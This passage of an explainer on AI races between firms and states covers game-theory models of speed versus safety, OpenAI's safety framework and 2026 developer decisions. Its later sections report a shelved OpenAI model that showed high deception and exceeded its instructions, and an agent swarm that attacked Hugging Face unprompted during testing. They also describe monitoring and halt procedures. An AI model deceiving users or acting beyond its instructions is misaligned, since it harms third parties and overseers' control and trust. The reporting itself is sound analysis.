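# The AI race between companies and between states: risks to fair competition, the balance of power and political freedom

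## What is the AI race, and what is it said to endanger?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. A small number of companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for the wealth and military strength they expect AI to bring. For more than a decade, writers on AI governance (the study of how laws, institutions and norms shape the technology) have argued that this competition is dangerous in itself, whoever wins.

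The companies leading the race are the *frontier developers*, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The firm that trains the model behind ChatGPT is a frontier developer, but a bank that rents the model to answer its customers' questions is not. In late 2026 the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. All of them depend on *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run their models.

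Some developers also publish *open-weight models*. Anyone may download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run or modify them. The developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released as an open-weight model.

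Many of the parties say they are racing towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. The same system could do a bookkeeper's work and a paralegal's without being rebuilt. *Superintelligence* would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program on a phone is already far better than any grandmaster, but only at chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, as AI systems that help with AI research produce better AI systems, which help more, and so on. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

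American fears of losing such a race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that set "global dominance" as the goal, and by September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scholars disagree about whether China's leaders are running the same race.

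### A sprint or an arms race

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) defined a technology race as a situation with large gains from relative advantage, that is, from being ahead of others. A student graded on a curve is in the same position, since a good answer earns a low grade if everyone else's is better.

That definition fits two kinds of contest that are easy to confuse. One is a sprint, won by whoever crosses the finish line first. The White House had this kind in mind when it compared AI to the space race, which the United States won when its astronauts stood on the Moon. The other is an arms race, which has no finish line. Two shops on one street are in an arms race of a sort if each keeps extending its opening hours because the other does, without either ever winning.

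Arbel and Tokson hold that AI is an endless contest, partly because knowledge spreads to rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed that a system could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI said little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version four months later. If leads are this short, a state could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, through conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who talk of winning should say openly if they mean this.

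People who think the AI race has a finish line usually take it to be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out and then reject an argument for racing based on this idea. The argument is that AI will eventually be so powerful that whichever state or company controls it can take control of the others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily, so coming second is intolerable.

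In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe prefers the term "strategic technology competition" to "arms race", because most of the rivalry between states concerns supply chains, infrastructure, industry, science and prestige, and only a small part concerns weapons. He also argues that AI may differ from nuclear weapons in how much states gain from further innovation. Once a state could be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads added little to its security, so the value of further innovation levelled off. Each improvement in AI may continue to bring an advantage. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many separate arms races, as countries and armed groups each develop algorithms for their own purposes.

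### How the argument took shape

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. If such a lead is possible, the order in which projects reach advanced AI could matter more than almost anything else about them, and every project has a reason to hurry.

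In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. These risks include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters because a government that believes it is in a race may act as if it were, regardless of what its rival is doing. More recently, a collection of essays from Cambridge (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) warns that the image of a race for supremacy hides much of the politics and economics that shape the technology.

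Dafoe's agenda, also from 2018, named four sources of catastrophe, which were robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and the slow erosion of values under competition. His wider list of risks also included an oligopolistic world market and shifts in national power. Dafoe treated the dangers as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. The agenda is a set of questions for researchers, and he warned that it was neither comprehensive nor authoritative.

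In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They divide it into a military race and a corporate race, and class it as a structural cause, meaning that nobody has to intend the harm. In their account, competitive pressure leads each party to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's best interest.

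*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts them under 24 headings. One heading, "Competitive dynamics", covers AI developers or "state-like actors" that build and deploy systems rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Surveillance and concentration of power each have their own heading, but war between states does not. The repository is therefore useful for seeing how people name the dangers, but it is a poor guide to how they are connected. It also does not record how likely or severe any of them is.

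### The chain of claims

Put together, this literature yields five claims. Each could be true or false on its own, although some lean on others.

**Competition raises the risk of accidents.** Safety work plausibly takes time and money, so a developer that expects large gains from coming first has a reason to do less of it. Rivals who see or suspect this have a reason to do the same. This can lead to a *race to the bottom*, in which each party lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to. Economists have formal models of why competitors accept such risks. Dafoe points to companies that appear to have taken excessive risks under pressure for profit, including Boeing with its 737 MAX airliner and Uber in its attempt to catch up in self-driving cars. Governments can also accept more risk in order to move faster. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of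 not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

**Competition distorts markets.** This claim sounds odd at first, since competition is what markets are supposed to contain. It makes more sense once two meanings of *fair competition* come apart:

- Between firms, it means rivalry on the merits. A baker may take customers from the shop next door by selling better or cheaper bread, but not by persuading the only mill in town to refuse it flour.
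- Between countries, it means trade without theft, subsidy or exclusion. A foreign baker may undersell the local one by working more efficiently. Complaints begin when the foreign government pays for the flour, bars imported loaves or helps itself to the recipe.

The worry about firms is that large ones have an advantage in AI. Dafoe describes a cycle in which a capable product attracts customers, the customers generate data, and the data improve the product. AI services are also expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer. For both reasons, a few companies could end up with most of the value. There were already worries about competition between countries when Dafoe wrote. Some people in the United States and Europe accused China of using its market power to extract know-how from Western firms, and China kept out Google and Facebook. A newer complaint is about *distillation*,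 which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. A government that protects a national champion to help it compete abroad may weaken competition at home. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, prepared an argument of this kind for Congress in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. He planned to say that a breakup would "strengthen Chinese companies".

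**A lead in AI shifts power between states.** The *balance of power* is the distribution of military and economic strength that keeps any one state from dominating the others. Technologies with many uses, such as steam power and electricity, have upset that balance before, because the countries that mastered them gained both wealth and arms. Hendrycks and colleagues add that weaker states sometimes adopt a new weapon faster than strong ones, so an unexpected state may take the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead.

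**The race makes conflict more likely.** This argument builds on the one about power. A state that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, in what historians call a *preventive war*. Two states that both overrate their chances may also stumble into a war that neither would have chosen with better information. Another risk exists whatever the states' relative strength. If rivals hand more of their military decisions to machines to keep up, an error could escalate faster than people can step in.

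**The race favours totalitarian uses of AI**, in which a state watches, censors, sorts or coerces a whole population so that opposition cannot form. The tools Dafoe lists are lie detection, the mapping of social networks, persuasion at scale, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officers willing to carry out repression, and the refusal of these people has been one of the checks on a ruler. Autonomous weapons would weaken this check because machines would not refuse for the reasons people do.

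None of that requires a race, since a dictator with no foreign rival might want the same tools. But Dafoe argues that competition gives actors who see large gains from being ahead an incentive to trade away transparency, accountability and democracy, just as they trade away safety. He later used the term *value erosion* for the general pattern, in which contestants come under pressure to sacrifice anything of value that reduces their performance in a high-stakes contest.

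The claims are separable, so people who agree on one often disagree on the next. Arbel and Tokson deny that a lead in AI would last, but think that racing for one makes accidents and war more likely. Both the White House and Rendall and colleagues take seriously the idea that AI could change which states dominate, but the White House concludes that the United States must win the race, while Rendall and colleagues conclude that it should avoid provoking one.

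## Why would competitors take risks that none of them wants?

A developer whose AI caused a catastrophe would suffer from it too, so it is not obvious why competition would make developers careless. Economists and political scientists have looked for an explanation in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players in their models usually end up in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, when the front row at a concert stands up, the rows behind have to stand as well. Everyone ends up with sore feet and the same view as before, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

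### One prize and one disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) applied this idea to AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

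A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. The teams do not care who wins if e is 0, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. Only the top two then matter, and the leader's safety depends on the gap between them, Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, since its expected payoff from winning is simply s. But if it takes too many precautions, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. To do so, the second team has to set its own safety below the leader's by slightly more than Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking does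 not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which nobody will try to overtake it, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing. Winning that way is worth about 0.2 to it, and so is letting the leader win, which gives a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%. The second team will run larger risks because losing has become worse, even though the teams are as skilled and as afraid of disaster as before.

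At an enmity of 0.6, both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution. The leader's payoff would double from 0.5 to 1, and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.4. But the second team cannot credibly promise to stay behind. Once the leader had slowed down, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. The leader foresees this, so it does not slow down.

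The model also has a parameter for how much teams differ in capability. If they differ widely, the risk is low because cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas in the report give a probability of disaster of zero when the teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when both know both.

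A team that does not know where it stands relative to its rivals has to choose its precautions for the average race, in which a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning but makes any victory more dangerous. If the team can see a rival close behind, it knows that a small cut may decide the race. Knowledge of rivals' positions can therefore be what Bostrom calls an *information hazard*, which is true information that does harm when it spreads.

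More teams usually increase the danger, because one of them is more likely to be close behind the leader. With five teams instead of two, the same formulas give 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

The information result depends on the strong assumption that even the slightest lead in score guarantees winning the race. Real projects also depend on luck, since a better-placed team may spend a year on an approach that fails. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a larger lead only improves the odds of winning. Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Some competitors discover that they are close together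 and cut safety drastically, while others discover that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is usually stronger, so public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are very decisive. Because the information hazard arises only in that extreme case, it is a poor argument for secrecy in general.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. The race becomes riskier the more the losers' systems contribute to the danger, because losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each competitor has a reason to leave precautions to the others.

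### How much is due to the prize?

Competitors in these models have two reasons to go too fast. They want to win, and they don't take into account the danger their speed poses to others. This danger to others is the *risk externality*, a negative externality in Dafoe's sense. Similarly, when three flatmates split the heating bill equally, each pays only a third of the cost of leaving a radiator on.

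*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the two pulls separately. The paper models three frontier developers, or labs, during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that arrives later is better prepared.

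A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future business of all three. Otherwise, every lab keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins the prize of commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

Gan compares how much danger a month's delay must remove before labs will accept it, first under a common rule and then in a race. The common rule sets one research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under it, labs accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (close to the probability of catastrophe when the danger is small) by 0.25 percentage points, because as a group they lose only by waiting longer for their money. A racing lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds requires three times as much,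 0.75 points. The prize for leadership adds another 7.5 points, because a lab that delays alone also reduces its chance of leading. The racing lab therefore rejects any delay that removes less than about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times the figure for the group.

The racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%. They nearly stop capability research, spending only 0.06% of their compute on it, and progress mainly because their compute doubles every six months. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

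Gan removes the pulls one at a time to find out how much each contributes, and the result depends on which is removed first. If speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap.

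| Probability of catastrophe when labs race | Gap due to the prize, if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two pulls multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger weighs every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as heavily relative to that danger. Removing either pull takes away most of the other's effect. It would be a mistake to quote the 91% alone, both for this reason and because the risk externality explains more than half of the gap on average at the lower level of danger.

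### Publication, and restraint by one lab

In this model, the labs would slow down if they all published their research findings at once, because they would all work from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also bring forward both the arrival and the danger for every lab. Each lab would then weigh the whole danger against the wait for profits, as under the common rule, and the labs would slow to the same pace without any agreement. The slowdown would not come from labs knowing more about their rivals' positions.

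Actual publication falls well short of this. A lab that releases its findings after six months has a six-month head start, and it can keep some research to itself. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can read the findings too. Releasing an open-weight model isn't the same either, since it gives rivals a finished product but not necessarily the research behind it.

Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. If only one lab cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as when the rule binds all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House accord of September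 2026, which the companies signed voluntarily and which sets no limit on speed.

Gan's results depend on assumptions. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrations, not estimates. He also assumed the growth of compute, the size of the prize and the amount of danger that comes late in the takeoff. Most importantly, he assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research. Because he fixed that share in advance and then calculated how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to produce it, the model does not show that labs race this hard.

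The calculation has no solution if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of the prize then makes 50% an equilibrium. Each month with a dangerous model carries more risk in a short takeoff, so labs avoid more risk by hurrying. When Gan instead keeps the prize's pull at its original strength, the labs race even faster, at the maximum share of 95%. The calculation also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the risk externality are then enough to push labs past the 50% share without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, although the questions did not concern a takeoff at full speed.

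An even more basic assumption is that waiting makes people safer because they learn. If time brought no new safety knowledge, a slower takeoff would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. The racing labs would then not slow down, and the common rule would not require them to.

### Would greater danger slow the race?

Two recent models disagree about whether competitors would stop racing once the danger became large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies when rivals deploy AGI, concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter them. Each rival would suffer the same loss whoever deployed first, so the loss does not affect its choice between deploying now and letting another go first.

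In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result with a model in which firms can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance, at a speed between zero and one. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. If it goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means advancing at the same speed as safety knowledge.

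Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). The loss is fairly small, because the rival has slowed down too. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk per unit of time is constant beyond the safety level, these two amounts divide races into three kinds:

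- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because racing is more profitable even when both firms race.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will keep racing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

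With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the middle range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set the risk at 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. This small difference is enough to keep both firms in a race they would rather leave. In this range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

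Two firms can support pacing with a threat that if either breaks away, the other will race for good. The threat works less well when a firm can hide its progress. Rivals can study a released model, but they cannot easily see what a firm is running internally. Suppose that safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, that pacing firms match it, and that a model stays hidden for six months before release. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Helping rivals find out sooner, for instance by letting outside evaluators report on internal models, makes pacing possible in more cases.

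In this repeated game, openness about capabilities makes the race safer, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose a safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to cut. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to catch cheating. Frontier developers release new AI models several times a year, so the repeated game describes them better, at least until one of them expects a lead that would end the contest.

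*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has negative value for the firms themselves. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. They may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

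Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger changes at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can improve safety because each firm can spend on both speed and precautions. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce safety in a market with few competitors.

In Gan's baseline calculation, too, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. The two models differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals slow down as well. In Gan's model with three labs, a small step back by one lab makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If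 the prize is worth less, they speed up. Neither model has been fitted to observed responses, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### When a lagging state gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a state's choice between using a new weapon at once and waiting until it understands the weapon better. Two states compete for a lasting strategic advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. A state may wait, or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a state that deploys the best it can build is also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. At the highest level of knowledge, this danger disappears. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, and a state that is beaten by its rival loses e, which again stands for enmity and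 is always less than 1.

A state that is behind can deploy only a crude version of the technology, which it does not understand well. It will take that risk only if enmity is too high for it to accept its rival's victory and the crude version has a reasonable chance of working. Greater enmity can make up for a somewhat lower chance of success, and vice versa. For example, Britain would probably not rush to deploy an unsafe weapon because the United States was about to develop the same one, but Russia might. The state in the lead may respond by also deploying early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

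A close race is therefore not always the most dangerous kind. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the danger falls as the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard was too far behind to try, catching up makes the race more dangerous because it adds a competitor.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave like this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they had fallen behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Each player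 bore the whole risk of their own unsafe choices, so passing risk on to others cannot explain their behaviour. However, these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the players were not running companies or governments.

Safer technology can also make a race between states more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues consider a case with an enmity of 0.3, in which one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster of more than about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever deploys it. If research lowers this risk to just under 17%, both states deploy that version at every stage, and the overall probability of disaster rises. It falls again only if the technology becomes safer still. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when drivers who get better brakes drive faster. The effect is weaker when enmity is high, because states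 may then be willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway, in which case making it safer only reduces the risk of disaster.

A leading state may also be able to get a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other technical discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that when the rewards of being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within certain ranges.

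### Where the models could mislead

Most of these models contain a prize for coming first, and its size matters a great deal. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on a lab's odds, racing labs put only 8% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When the effect is doubled instead, labs put in 95% and the probability rises to 81%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but it may be small if Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon copy each advance. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, yet firms may still race forever because each step forward earns them more money.

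The models also simplify the disaster, which happens once or not at all and usually destroys everything the competitors care about. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, notes that the disaster in that model wipes out all the value of the technology. It also mentions damage to critical infrastructure as a possible harm, which could leave the companies in business. After a smaller accident, a company might lose customers or face a lawsuit, and its competitors could learn from the damage. A model with a single, final disaster leaves out such lessons, so it may exaggerate how long a careless race can last. But it may also miss the danger that a few years without a serious accident make everyone overconfident.

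The assumption that safety work slows companies down is probably weakest for everyday products. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files is unsafe and hard to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should make companies safer against many types of accident. The argument does not extend to rare catastrophes, because customers can see when a product keeps failing but cannot compare two companies' chances of causing a disaster that has never happened. Most of the harm would also fall on people who bought nothing from either company.

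Labs would still have an incentive to race even if safety research became more productive. In Gan's model, they respond by going faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Requiring every lab in the model to devote a quarter of its compute to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54% if they continue to race. If they also follow a common rule on speed, the probability falls to 4%.

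## Do developers cut safety when rivals press them?

In many theoretical models of the race, developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Real developers make these choices in private, so outsiders rely on what companies publish, what employees tell journalists and how the AI systems behave. The public record on OpenAI is fairly detailed and includes the company's written rule on what it may do if a rival is less careful.

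### A rule about careless rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published a *safety framework*, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the precautions each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For example, a model is High if it could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

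The framework's 15 April 2025 version also says OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though by August it was preparing a new version.

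Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a single line from OpenAI, which said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement gives the conditions for such an adjustment.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a precaution achieves less once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. A pharmacist who insists on a prescription prevents little harm if the shop next door sells the same pills to anyone. This argument works for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. It works badly for accidents, because if a rival's AI might already escape its developer's control, releasing another that might escape adds to the danger.

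The rule would limit a race to the bottom but not prevent one. Suppose five developers adopt it, and safeguards can be graded from 0 to 10. Four developers are at 8, and the fifth releases a dangerous model at 2. Each of the four may then lower its safeguards to just above 2, provided it judges that this adds little to the overall risk. That condition might stop the first of the four from lowering its safeguards, but it becomes easier to meet each time another developer does so, because attackers already have more models to choose from. The four would end up close to the fifth developer's standard, though not below it.

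Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this judgement. The group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

### Shorter reviews

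When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. These reports are better evidence that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards than a rule that only permits it to do so.

Pressure from rivals could explain this, but OpenAI gives another possible reason in the framework. It now releases better models more often, so it relies on automated tests that it can run on every model, and checks those tests with slower studies such as laboratory trials. Automation can shorten a review without making it less thorough, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. Competition may still be one reason why OpenAI releases models so often.

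The evidence about staff is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Even if the newspaper is right, disbanding the team does not show that OpenAI did less safety work or was reacting to a rival.

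It can be hard to tell whether a developer has become more or less careful. In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would deal with it through other policies. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category. OpenAI did not mention rivals as a reason for either change.

### Restraint that cost something

Competition does not always override caution. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models they could have sold.

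On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

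OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. But customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons. A model that customers liked but that endangered other people would be a harder test. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

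OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer. During a test, a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The company cited this incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, along with early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

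OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which it expected to need about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that set it off.

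OpenAI clearly gave up some speed here, since it could have used the extra compute for research. But it acted after its own embarrassing accident, so the case does not show that a developer will slow down before anything has gone wrong. It fits the idea that smaller accidents make companies more careful. Models with a single, final disaster leave out this effect.

Other work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's own leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards meet that standard.

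Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model. A company that does this loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, so it need not fall behind in the race. Safety research gets more time to catch up only if the company also slows development.

### Can companies compete on safety?

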